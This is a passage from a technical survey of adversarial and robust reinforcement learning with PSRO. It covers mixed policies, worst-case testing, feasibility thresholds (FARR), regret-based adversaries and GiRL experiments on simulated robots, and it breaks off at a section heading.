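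A mixture is better suited to repeated use. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) makes the general point that randomized decisions suit someone who will act several times and cares about the total reward. If the robot drew a new policy for each of 100 episodes in left wind, its average return would fall between about 3.2 and 4.8 in roughly 95 per cent of cases. A robot that drew once and kept the same policy would average either 8 or 0.

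If single episodes matter most, the designer can change the payoff, for example by scoring an episode 1 when its return is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Upright then scores 1 in all weathers, while the even mix of braces averages ½ in either wind. PSRO applied to these scores would choose upright.

The adversary may know the mixture's probabilities, and the guarantee still holds. In the formulation of Wang and colleagues, for instance, the adversary chooses with full knowledge of the learner's policy. But it must not know which policy the robot has drawn for the episode. If it does, it can choose the worst task for each policy separately, and the learner can count only on the left side of this inequality:

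$$\sum_{\pi}\sigma(\pi)\min_{\theta}U(\pi,\theta)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\sum_{\pi}\sigma(\pi)\,U(\pi,\theta).$$

For the even mix of braces, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4. The robot must draw its brace independently of the task. The wind can't react to the draws, but the two could still be correlated by coincidence. If the robot braced left every morning and right every afternoon, and the wind usually turned at noon, the robot could brace the wrong way nearly every time.

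### Replacing the mixture with one policy

A single policy is easier to store and inspect than a pool, and with enough memory it can reproduce the mixture exactly. By Kuhn's theorem, as stated in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), if a player remembers everything it has observed and done (perfect recall), every mixture has an equivalent strategy that randomizes at each decision instead of once at the start.

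Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, use a formula for this strategy in their work on poker. For a mixture that draws policy $\pi_i$ with probability $\sigma_i$, the equivalent policy chooses action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i\,x_i(h)\,\pi_i(a\mid h)}{\sum_i\sigma_i\,x_i(h)}.$$

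Here $x_i(h)$ is the probability that policy $i$ would have taken all the actions in the history, given the observations at each point. Policies that would have acted differently lose weight. In the wind example, the robot first braces left or right with equal probability. If it braces left, the weight of the policy that braces right falls to zero, and the robot keeps bracing left. A policy without memory of its first move would choose a side at random again at every step and keep switching sides.

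The task does not appear in the formula because it affects the robot's observations in the same way for any policy that has taken the same actions, so its contribution cancels. The single policy therefore has the same expected return as the mixture on every task, and the same worst case. Like the mixture, it earns nothing in half of its episodes in left wind.

Using the formula directly means keeping every network that has a positive probability. Distillation instead trains one network to imitate them all. Heinrich and Silver describe collecting the training data by playing whole episodes with each policy in proportion to its probability and recording the actions. Supervised learning then fits a network to these examples. *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) compressed a policy that combined responses to several opponents into a network the size of a single response.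 In a simulated gathering game, the smaller network performed as well as the original, with slightly higher variance. This result does not guarantee that distillation preserves worst-case performance, so a distilled policy needs its own worst-case test, because a small copying error might matter only on a rare task.

A policy with memory can also do better than the mixture. Suppose the robot scores one point less when it has to feel the wind before choosing a stance than when it knows the weather from the start. It then earns 7 in wind from either side and 9 in calm. This policy guarantees 7 without randomization, compared with 4 for the mixture of policies that cannot adapt. A learner limited to policies without memory could therefore reach an exploitability of zero among those policies and still guarantee far less than the robot could achieve with memory.

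Wang and colleagues construct a policy that learns about a fixed adversary while acting. They prove that its performance approaches the best possible as the discount factor approaches 1, which gives distant rewards more weight.

But learning takes time, and early mistakes may be irreversible. The robot with two possible goals has no time to try both, so even with perfect memory it must choose one at the start, and randomizing that choice still gives it the best guarantee.

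### Tasks and conditions outside the guarantee

The minimum in the bound covers only the allowed tasks, $\Theta$. Lanier and colleagues stress that such a guarantee applies only to variations the adversary can produce. For example, a robot trained for wind from the left and right has no guarantee for wind from behind, or for ice. Yang and colleagues leave tasks absent from training to future work.

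The guarantee also relies on returns measured in a simulator. If a policy could earn up to $g$ less in the real world than in the matching simulated task, the guarantee drops by $g$, and estimating $g$ requires real-world trials. The real environment may have no matching task, because hidden variables can make it seem to react to the past in ways that no fixed task in $\Theta$ reproduces.

### Testing the worst case

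A fair test keeps the mixture and its probabilities fixed and runs a new search for the worst task. The training pool is a poor test set because PSRO chose the mixture to do well on those tasks. Repeating the search used in training is little better, since it may miss the same tasks again. A different search method with a larger budget gives a more independent check.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to games between trained players. They freeze one player and train a new opponent to beat it, using search and reinforcement learning. In small games, their estimates converge to the true exploitability. In larger games, the new opponents learned to exploit both weak and strong players, including an AlphaZero agent. Testing a frozen mixture against tasks often takes less compute, because the tester only has to run the mixture, not train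 an opponent.

Such a test can prove that a policy is fragile, but usually not that it is robust. Any bad task it finds puts an upper limit on the worst-case return. If it finds none, the conclusion depends on how it searched:

- **Grid search** is practical when tasks have only a few parameters, and Lanier and colleagues used it for their simulated robots. If the return changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between tasks, and no allowed task is further than $r$ from a grid point, then $e_a\le Lr$. This fails if the return changes abruptly, for example at the height where a step becomes too tall for a robot to climb.
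- **Random search** limits how common bad tasks are. If none of 300 independently drawn tasks has a return below 3, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of tasks from the same distribution do. Those few tasks could still be disastrous.

Noise can also distort the result. Suppose the mixture's true expected return is 4 on each of 121 tasks, and every episode earns either 0 or 8. With 100 episodes per task, the lowest of the 121 averages would typically be about 3 by chance. Rerunning the worst-looking tasks with new episodes corrects this. As a similar precaution, the capture-the-flag study raised the number of simulations for its final mixtures from 20 to 100.

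A failed test may not require more training, because the pool may already contain a safer mixture. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) judges a pool by its least exploitable mixture against all opponents in the full game, including those outside the restricted game. In the wind example, adding right wind to the payoff matrix after the third stage brought the upright policy back into the mixture without new training. However, once a test reveals a task, that task becomes part of the training data, so the new mixture needs another independent search.

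## How is the adversary kept from choosing impossible tasks?

An adversary that gains whatever the learner loses can win easily by choosing a task that no policy can solve. Suppose the wind example includes a fourth task, a hurricane in which upright and both braces earn 0. The adversary then chooses the hurricane every time. Every policy now has a worst-case return of 0, so all policies count as optimal, even one that always braces left and falls over in right wind. PSRO can then stop with an exploitability of zero, even though the robot may have learned nothing about ordinary wind.

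*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes the same problem for a self-driving car. The adversary picks an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed, and the car loses its grip whatever it does. Training on such conditions doesn't teach the car to drive in good weather. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) reports this happening with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied extra torques to the robot's joints without seeing the robot's state. Over 300 training iterations, the limit on these torques rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. An adversary rewarded for low returns then drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

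If tasks have only one or two parameters, the designer can narrow the allowed ranges by hand until the worst task is hard but possible. Some designers write checks instead, as Sygkounas and colleagues did for their generated environments. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) counts a grid-world problem as solvable if the agent can reach the objects it needs, opening locked doors with keys it can reach. This works because the doors and keys fully determine what the agent can reach. No such rule is available for a walking robot under random pushes. Lanier and colleagues expect that an adversary choosing tasks for a warehouse robot would find unreachable items and permanently blocked corridors faster than a designer could write rules against them.

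### Limits on the task distribution

The designer can also leave every task in the game and limit the task distribution instead, as Yang and colleagues do. With a reference distribution $p_0$, such as the one used for domain randomization, and a distance budget $\varepsilon$, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \min_{q:\,D(q,p_0)\le\varepsilon}\ U(\sigma,q)$$

A common choice for the distance $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_\theta q(\theta)\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)}$. If $p_0$ gives 20 tasks equal probability, putting all the probability on one task gives a divergence of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, so any smaller budget forces the adversary to spread probability across tasks. Its best distribution is then proportional to $p_0(\theta)\,e^{-U(\sigma,\theta)/\tau}$, which favours tasks with low returns. The budget sets $\tau$, which controls how strongly those tasks are favoured.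 *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) uses a similar limit for an adversary that gradually turns an initial task distribution into a harder one.

The budget has no natural units, so it is hard to set. According to *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a policy trained with too large a budget has to handle too many tasks and may adapt more slowly to each. The same can happen if the distance poorly matches how tasks vary in practice. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, doesn't account for how similar two tasks are. If a light breeze and a hurricane are equally likely under $p_0$, moving probability from calm weather to either one increases the divergence by the same amount.

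With finitely many tasks, a cap on each task's probability is easier to interpret. Suppose there are 20 tasks, a cap of 0.1 and no lower bounds. The adversary wants the lowest average return, so it gives 0.1 to the learner's worst task, 0.1 to the next worst, and so on until it runs out of probability after ten tasks. If $U_{(1)}\le U_{(2)}\le\dots\le U_{(20)}$ are the learner's returns in order, then

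$$\min_{\substack{0\le q_i\le 0.1\\ \sum_i q_i=1}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{20}q_i\,U_i\;=\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}U_{(i)}.$$

The learner's objective is therefore its mean return on its ten worst tasks. With a cap of 0.2, the adversary can put all its probability on five tasks, so the objective is the mean return on the worst five. A cap of 0.05 forces equal probabilities, which gives domain randomization, and a cap of 1 gives the worst-case return. Yang and colleagues used caps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They also allow lower bounds on the probabilities, which give the average return over all tasks some weight in the objective.

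Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) study this objective in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*. They use its name from finance, conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks. With $N$ equally likely tasks and a cap of $c$, $\alpha=1/(cN)$, so caps of 0.1 and 0.2 on 20 tasks correspond to the worst half and the worst quarter. Greenberg and colleagues argue that the pure worst case may be meaningless where some bad outcomes are unavoidable, as in certain medical treatments.

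In the wind example with a hurricane, a cap of ½ solves the problem. The adversary puts half its probability on the hurricane, but the robot earns 0 there whatever it does, so the hurricane doesn't affect which policy is best. The other half goes to the worst ordinary weather, and the learner returns to the even mix of braces, which earns 4 in all three kinds of ordinary weather. With two different hurricanes, the adversary could put all its probability on them, and training would be useless again. A cap of $c$ fails this way once the number of impossible tasks reaches $1/c$.

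Lowering the cap protects against a larger number of impossible tasks but weakens the guarantee for the possible ones. With a cap of 0.1, a policy is judged by its mean over its ten worst tasks, so a policy that earns 0 on one solvable task and 10 on all the others scores 9. That score largely hides the failure, even if failing that task breaks the robot.

Caps also complicate PSRO when the adversary's pool starts small. Five tasks cannot satisfy a cap of 0.1, since their probabilities would sum to at most 0.5. Yang and colleagues avoid this by starting with all 20 tasks in the payoff matrix. An adversary that discovers tasks one at a time would need at least ten at the start, or a looser cap in the early rounds. The cap also changes the adversary's best response from a single task to a distribution over several.

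Outside PSRO, training for the worst fraction of tasks has brought modest gains in at least one simple test. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) compares methods on a simulated point robot that gets a few exploratory moves before heading for a goal. On the worst half of the goals, standard model-agnostic meta-learning averaged −29.2 and the best tail-focused method averaged −28.4. This difference could be noise, because there were only four runs and the uncertainties were around one point. The average over all goals improved more clearly, from −21.1 to −19.2.

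How a method samples tasks also matters. Greenberg and colleagues first tried drawing tasks at random and training only on the worst fraction, which discards most of the data. This failed entirely in their simulated robot tests, while a version that oversampled harder tasks improved returns on them. PSRO avoids discarding data because the simulator draws tasks directly from the adversary's mixture.

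### A penalty for infeasible tasks

Lanier and colleagues make impossible tasks unprofitable for the adversary. In their method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), the designer chooses a threshold $\lambda$, and a task counts as feasible if some policy can earn at least that much on it. Let $b(\theta)$ be the best return any policy can achieve on task $\theta$. The feasible set is

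$$\mathcal F^{\lambda}=\{\theta\in\Theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\lambda\},\qquad b(\theta)=\max_{\pi}U(\pi,\theta),$$

and the payoff to the learner becomes

$$U^{\lambda}(\pi,\theta)=\begin{cases}U(\pi,\theta)&\text{if }b(\theta)\ge\lambda,\\ C&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The game is still zero-sum. If the adversary chooses an infeasible task, it pays the learner a large constant $C$, whatever the learner does.

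Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch a bowl. The adversary hides the bowl in the left cabinet, in the middle cabinet, which is harder to reach, or in the right cabinet, which is locked. The robot doesn't know where the bowl is and must decide whether to try. A failed attempt costs it something. With returns made up for illustration, the game could look like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right (locked) |
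|---|---|---|---|
| Try to fetch the bowl | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this game the robot can guarantee a payoff of 0 by doing nothing, and trying with any positive probability would lower its worst-case payoff. It therefore never tries, which makes it useless even if people only ever put bowls in the unlocked cabinets. Lanier and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and $C=500$, which changes both entries in the right-hand column to 500. The adversary now prefers the middle cabinet, and the robot always tries.

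Their proof that this works in general takes only a few steps. Choose $C$ larger than any return the learner could earn. For any infeasible task $\theta'$, any feasible task $\theta$ and any policy $\pi$, the adversary's payoffs then satisfy

$$-U^{\lambda}(\pi,\theta')=-C\;<\;-U(\pi,\theta)=-U^{\lambda}(\pi,\theta).$$

Every infeasible task is therefore worse for the adversary than every feasible one, no matter what the learner does. Infeasible tasks are thus strictly dominated, and no equilibrium gives them positive probability. Deleting them leaves the original game on $\mathcal F^\lambda$, which is the game the designer wanted, so an equilibrium of the penalized game is also an equilibrium of that game. The only other requirement is that at least one task is feasible.

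The penalty changes only the payoff matrix in PSRO. The learner can't affect whether a task is feasible, so it trains on its ordinary rewards. The meta-solver uses the penalized payoffs and assigns infeasible tasks zero probability, as long as the pool contains at least one feasible task.

The proof assumes $b(\theta)$ is known, but in practice it has to be estimated. Lanier and colleagues train a separate policy on each task in the adversary's pool and check whether that policy reaches the threshold. Apart from sampling noise, this estimate can be too low but never too high. If training fails on a solvable task, the task looks infeasible, so the adversary avoids it and the learner never trains on it. The measured worst case then excludes a task the robot may face.

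The method of So and colleagues uses this asymmetry. In their problems, the only aim is to avoid unsafe states, such as collisions, and the dynamics are deterministic. One safe run therefore proves that a task is feasible, while an unsafe run may only mean that the policy is poor. Their algorithm remembers every task that any policy has solved and trains a feasibility classifier on these tasks and the current policy's results. In theory, the ideal classifier never labels an impossible task as feasible. Training then combines tasks from the original distribution, tasks that no policy has yet solved, and solved tasks on which the current policy does badly. In simulated robot problems, the resulting policies were safe on over 50 per cent more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method's policies. The approach needs no return threshold because safety is all or nothing,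 but its policies observe the task's parameters, whereas the learner in this game does not.

Lanier and colleagues tested FARR in a small grid world and on three simulated robots. They compared it with an adversary rewarded for low returns, an adversary rewarded for regret, and domain randomization. They used PSRO with the same learning algorithm to solve all three adversarial games, while domain randomization needed only a single policy. They scored each method by its worst average return on any feasible task.

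Lava World is a five-by-five grid world with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary can hide the goal in any cell except the starting one, including lava cells. The agent loses one point for each step until it finds the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. With $\lambda=-10$, only goals on the platform are feasible.

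The adversary rewarded for low returns always chose lava goals. An agent that searches for 20 steps without reaching the goal loses 20 points, so the learner's best response was to jump into the lava at once. Learners trained with domain randomization did the same, because most cells are lava. FARR's adversary chose only goals on the platform, and its learner had the highest worst-case return on feasible goals.

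The random-push experiment used MuJoCo's HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D robots, which move in a vertical plane. Some settings of the two push parameters made progress almost impossible. Lanier and colleagues used three feasibility thresholds for each robot, such as 200, 400 and 600 for Hopper. To find out which tasks were actually feasible, they trained seven policies to completion at each of 121 settings on a grid over the two parameters.

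FARR achieved good worst-case returns for all three robots across the thresholds. The adversary rewarded for low returns consistently chose conditions that no policy could handle, and the policies trained against it failed. Domain randomization and the regret objective sometimes worked, as on Hopper with a threshold of 600, but at other thresholds they left the robot vulnerable to some feasible task. FARR's final adversary chose a mix of tasks near the edge of the feasible region and easier tasks further inside it.

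These results are good evidence that a correct threshold helps, but they do not show what happens when the threshold is wrong, because the same $\lambda$ defined both FARR's training game and the test tasks. The other methods had no access to $\lambda$. The adversary also had only two parameters to choose, so its random search could cover the possibilities fairly well. With dozens of parameters, most random tasks might be infeasible or too easy to be useful.

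Lanier and colleagues suggest setting the threshold $\lambda$ to the lowest return that an ideal policy would get on any task in deployment. This is easy when completing the task guarantees a known minimum return. In the wind example, the best possible returns are 8 in wind from either side, 10 in calm and 0 in the hurricane. Any threshold above 0 and up to 8 removes only the hurricane. A threshold of 9 also removes both ordinary winds, so training produces a robot that stands upright and earns only 2 when the wind blows. A threshold of 0 keeps the hurricane and brings back the original problem.

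### Regret as the adversary's payoff

Another option is to reward the adversary for the learner's regret instead of its low return:

$$R(\pi,\theta)=b(\theta)-U(\pi,\theta),\qquad \min_{\sigma}\ \max_{\theta}\ \sum_{\pi}\sigma(\pi)\,R(\pi,\theta).$$

If no policy can earn anything on a task, the learner's regret is zero, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Subtracting each return in the wind example from the best in its column gives:

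| Regret | Left wind | Calm | Right wind | Hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Brace left | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Brace right | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The hurricane is excluded without any threshold. Tasks that are too easy are also excluded, because the learner already does as well as possible on them.

Regret also depends on $b(\theta)$, so it too must be estimated. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a second policy, the antagonist, alongside the learner. Both play each task the adversary creates. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return over several episodes minus the learner's average return. The adversary and antagonist are both rewarded for increasing this gap, which favors tasks that the antagonist can solve and the learner cannot.

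Dennis and colleagues prove that if the learner, adversary, and antagonist reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly make the best response to the learner, then the learner's policy minimizes its maximum regret. Without this coordination, they can guarantee only that the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is weak. This holds because the learner could always match the antagonist's performance by copying it, so at equilibrium the antagonist does no better than the learner on the chosen task. If the antagonist did better on any other task, the adversary would switch to it.

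In the PAIRED maze experiments, an adversary rewarded for low returns often built mazes with unreachable goals, while PAIRED's adversary built mazes that became harder as the two policies improved. On a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the policies had trained on, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 40 per cent of trials. Learners trained against the low-return adversary succeeded in 10 per cent, and those trained with domain randomization never succeeded.

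Estimated regret can fail at the start of training, when neither policy can solve anything. It can't distinguish an impossible task from a solvable one that is beyond the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried a version in which the adversary filled in the maze cell by cell, and the paths the learners could solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version they adopted. They suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind produced mostly impossible mazes. Both policies would then fail, so the estimated regret would be zero and the adversary would have no signal to learn from.

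*Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) also searches for the task with the largest gap to the optimal return, but uses a learned model of the dynamics to find it. MIRROR, the patrol planner of Xu and colleagues, uses PSRO to solve a regret game in which the return is the amount of wildlife left at the end. Regret suits this problem because some poaching patterns might cause heavy losses under any patrol plan. An adversary rewarded for low returns would concentrate on those patterns, even if better planning could save few animals.

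Using regret barely changes the learner's side of PSRO. Against a mixture $q$ of tasks, the learner's expected regret is

$$\sum_{\theta}q(\theta)\,b(\theta)-\sum_{\theta}q(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta).$$

The first sum does not depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is the one with the highest expected return. Xu and colleagues can therefore train the learner with ordinary reinforcement learning. Only the adversary's oracle and the payoff matrix need the extra term. They fill in the matrix by subtracting each policy's return on a task from the best return that any known policy achieves on that task.

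MIRROR was tested in a simulator based on seven years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The records showed that patrolling a square deters poachers from returning to it but pushes poaching into neighbouring squares. In simulated parks of 25 to 100 squares, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting. It beat a plan based on the midpoint of each unknown parameter's range and two learners trained against step-by-step adversaries, one of which was rewarded for regret. Its advantage grew with the length of the planning period.

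The comparison with the other regret-based learner is the most informative, since the rest were not trying to minimize regret. But Xu and colleagues measured maximum regret using only the tasks and policies in their enlarged payoff matrix. A separate search might have found parameters with higher regret, or better patrol policies that would have raised the measured regret on the existing parameters.

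### Regret that training cannot remove

High regret is a useful training signal only if the learner can reduce it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can stall when the learner can't. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns −1. The learner can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 in both mazes. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

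Regret is 1 in the T-mazes and can never exceed 0.9 in an ordinary maze, so the adversary always chooses the two T-mazes, each half the time. The learner guesses correctly half the time and cannot improve. It never practises in the ordinary mazes, although it could learn to solve them all. The game is still at an equilibrium, because a policy that fails in every ordinary maze has the same maximum regret, 1, as a policy that solves them.

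If the learner cannot see which task it faces, some regret may be unavoidable. In the wind example, a policy without memory cannot do well in both left and right wind. Unavoidable regret hinders training if the adversary focuses on tasks like these and ignores others that the learner could recognize and improve on. An adversary rewarded for low returns can cause the same problem by concentrating on a few tasks where the learner cannot improve any further.

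Beukman and colleagues propose solving a sequence of games, starting with the ordinary regret game. After each game, the algorithm fixes the learner's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the tasks the adversary used, removes those tasks, and solves the regret game for the rest, until no tasks are left. In the example, the learner would first settle on guessing in the T-mazes and then learn the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy still has the lowest possible maximum regret over all tasks. The worst regret on the remaining tasks never rises from one stage to the next.

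ReMiDi is an approximate version of this method. One test compared it with a standard regret-based method that trains on a stored set of high-regret tasks. The learner had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Sometimes it could see which lever was correct, and sometimes it had to guess for ten times the reward. The standard method trained almost entirely on the guessing tasks and did badly even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi guessed just as well and always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer. In another test, which mixed walking with guessing a hidden action, ReMiDi raised the Ant robot's walking return from −50 to 257.

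Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain a lot of unavoidable regret. They say that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could often do well on every task, and partly because earlier methods estimated regret imperfectly, which kept their adversaries from settling on the worst tasks. The refinement also requires checking whether a given sequence of observations could have come from a task in an earlier stage. This was easy to compute in the test environments but might not be in a complex simulator.

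### Threshold or regret?

Even without stalling, minimizing regret differs from maximizing the worst-case return. In the regret table above, the learner's best mixture stands upright a quarter of the time and braces in each direction three eighths of the time. Its expected regret is 4.5 in all three ordinary kinds of weather, and its expected return is 5.5 in calm but only 3.5 in wind from either side. Bracing in each direction half the time guarantees an expected return of 4, but its regret in calm is 6. Minimizing regret therefore lowers the worst-case return from 4 to 3.5, because the best stance earns more in calm, where its return is 10, than in wind.

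The same conflict appears in the Lava World experiment. The adversary rewarded for regret chose mostly goals on the platform, but its learner still had a lower worst-case return on feasible goals than FARR's learner. Some policies have positive regret on lava goals, because an agent that searches in vain loses 20 points while one that jumps into the lava straight away loses only about 15. The adversary can therefore still gain by including some of these goals. Lanier and colleagues conclude that regret is useful for training a broadly capable agent when the designer has no preference over tasks, but is not designed to find the hardest feasible tasks.

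Regret is most useful when nobody can name a sensible threshold, or when no single threshold suits every task. For the robot with two goals, the best possible return is 6 at the near goal and 3 at the far one. A threshold of 4 would label the far goal infeasible, although the robot can easily walk there. Regret avoids this problem by comparing each return with the best possible return on the same task.

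Minimizing the maximum regret also guarantees success on every solvable task, provided that some policy can achieve this and that success and failure are clearly separate. Dennis and colleagues assume that all returns fall into two bands, with a gap between them that is larger than the spread within either one. A policy that succeeds on every solvable task then always has regret smaller than the gap. A policy that fails on a solvable task has regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimize the maximum regret. Maximizing the worst-case return offers no such guarantee. In one of their examples, it favors a policy that never succeeds, earning 0 on both a solvable task and an impossible one, over a policy that earns 100 on the solvable task and −1 on the impossible one.

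FARR and regret both need the best possible return $b(\theta)$, but errors in estimating it affect them differently. For FARR, an underestimate matters only if it moves a task below the threshold, which removes the task from training. In a regret game, every underestimate reduces the adversary's reward for choosing that task, even if the task stays in the game. In both cases, any policy already in the pool that does better on a task than the policy trained for it raises the estimate of $b(\theta)$, and PSRO has to run those policy-task pairs anyway to fill in the payoff matrix.

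## What have learners gained in experiments?

In the FARR and MIRROR experiments, learners trained with PSRO had better worst-case returns or lower regret than the alternatives. Both tests closely matched the training objective. Other researchers have applied the method to a wider range of problems, from robot walking to box packing, and have measured its performance in other ways.

Yang and colleagues measured the average return under the worst mix of 20 tasks, which is close to a worst-case return. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Improving Generalization Ability of TSP Solvers* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) and *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured average results on collections of routing and packing problems. Sygkounas and colleagues measured how often a program succeeded, both in environments their system had generated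 and in standard ones. A good benchmark average shows that a learner can handle problems it didn't train on, but the learner may still do very badly on one of them.

Only some of these experiments involve reinforcement learning:

| Study | Learner | How the learner improves | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Neural network that controls a four-legged robot | Reinforcement learning | Return under the worst allowed mix of the training tasks |
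| Wang and colleagues | Neural network that plans routes | Reinforcement learning | Average excess route length |
| Ke and colleagues | Short program inside a fixed packing or routing algorithm | A language model rewrites the program | Average excess cost |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | Program that steers an agent or a car | A language model rewrites the program | Success rate |

### The worst mix of 20 known tasks

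GiRL, the method of Yang and colleagues, has the most direct test of robustness to a chosen task distribution, because an adversary picks the distribution in both training and testing. The learner controls the Ant robot in two families of 20 tasks. One family is the set of target positions on a circle. In the other, the robot has to match a target speed, with targets evenly spaced between 0 and 3. Returns in the speed family are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

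In each round, the learner's oracle uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) to train a network that can adapt quickly to any one task. If $w$ stands for the weights and $U(w,\theta)$ for the expected return on task $\theta$, MAML repeats these steps:

1. Draw several tasks from the adversary's mixture.
2. On each task, run a few episodes and take one step towards a higher return. This gives separate weights for each task, $w'_\theta=w+\alpha\nabla_w U(w,\theta)$.
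3. Run new episodes with the adapted weights.
4. Change the original weights so that the adapted networks do better, $w\leftarrow w+\beta\nabla_w\sum_\theta U(w'_\theta,\theta)$.

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the steps.

The meta-solver starts from equal probabilities and shifts them gradually. A policy gains probability if it earns more than the current average, and a task gains probability if the learner earns less than average on it. With payoff matrix $M$, the rates of change are

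$$\dot\sigma_i=\sigma_i\left[(Mq)_i-\sigma^\top Mq\right],\qquad \dot q_j=q_j\left[\sigma^\top Mq-(\sigma^\top M)_j\right].$$

Suppose the adversary gives two tasks equal probability, and the learner's mixture earns 6 on one and 2 on the other. The average is 4, so the probability of the harder task rises at a rate of $\tfrac12\times(4-2)=1$, and the probability of the easier one falls at the same rate.

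After each step, the meta-solver lowers any task probability above the cap to the cap, raises any below the lower limit to that limit, and rescales them all to add up to 1. Rescaling can push a task over the cap again, so the meta-solver repeats the process until every probability is within the limits. With a cap of 0.1, for example, cutting one task from 0.15 to 0.1 leaves a total of 0.95, and rescaling then raises that task to about 0.105. A modified linear program could also solve the game, since caps and lower limits are linear constraints. Yang and colleagues designed this procedure because they thought a standard linear program could not handle the limits.

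To test the learner, Yang and colleagues freeze its policies and their probabilities. They measure each policy's return on all 20 tasks and average the returns over the learner's mixture. The adversary then finds the allowed task distribution with the lowest average return. With each task's probability capped at 0.3 and no lower limits, nearly all the probability falls on the three worst tasks. In some tests, the policies first get a few steps of extra training on each task, and the adversary chooses the distribution after seeing the results.

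The baseline is a single MAML network trained with all 20 tasks equally likely. Yang and colleagues compare it with two versions of GiRL, one that restarts the network from scratch in each round and one that continues training the previous network. These are the results with caps of 0.3 in GiRL's training and in the test. Standard deviations over three runs are in brackets:

| | MAML | GiRL, restarted | GiRL, continued |
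|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, no adaptation | −77.5 (6.7) | −46.1 (8.8) | −29.7 (1.3) |
| Speed, five adaptation steps | −61.6 (6.2) | −43.6 (8.6) | −32.3 (5.4) |
| Position, no adaptation | 149.3 (48.1) | 193.5 (13.8) | 127.1 (27.0) |
| Position, five adaptation steps | 143.5 (43.3) | 197.3 (10.0) | 132.8 (25.5) |

The gain on the speed tasks is large compared with the spread between runs. GiRL's return also fell less when a higher cap gave the test adversary more freedom. When the test cap rose from 0.1 to 0.3, MAML's return without adaptation fell by 31 points, from −46.2 to −77.5, while that of the continued version of GiRL, trained with a cap of 0.3, fell by only 8. The continued version therefore performed more evenly across tasks, as well as better.

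The results on the position tasks are less favourable. Only the restarted version had a higher mean than MAML in every setting Yang and colleagues report, although they conclude that their methods consistently outperform MAML. The continued version beat MAML on the position tasks in only 7 of 27 settings, and all 7 had a training cap of 0.2. They suspect that a network already trained on earlier task distributions has trouble finding a good policy for the new one. Even the restarted version's 44-point lead without adaptation is smaller than the standard deviation of MAML's three runs, so chance could account for a good part of it.

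A designer would also have to know in advance which version to use. Continuing worked better on the speed tasks and restarting worked better on the position tasks, but Yang and colleagues give no rule for predicting which will do better. Always restarting would still have beaten MAML in both families, but with a smaller gain on the speed tasks.

GiRL also had several policies (for example, five), while MAML had one. Mixing policies can raise a worst-case average even if no adversary took part in training, as the even mix of braces did in the wind example. Five MAML networks trained separately on equally likely tasks might do badly on different tasks, and in that case a mixture of them would score better in this test than any single one. Without a comparison to such a mixture, it is unclear how much of GiRL's gain came from the adversary's choice of tasks.

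The adaptation tests favour GiRL for a similar reason. Every policy in its mixture gets extra training on each task, so five policies use five times as many practice episodes as MAML's single network. Yang and colleagues leave to future work how to divide a limited number of episodes between policies.

The learner was tested on the same 20 tasks it trained on, so the experiment measures robustness to new task probabilities but not to new tasks. Yang and colleagues also don't report returns with all 20 tasks equally likely, so their results don't show whether training for robustness lowers the average return.

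### Harder maps for a route planner

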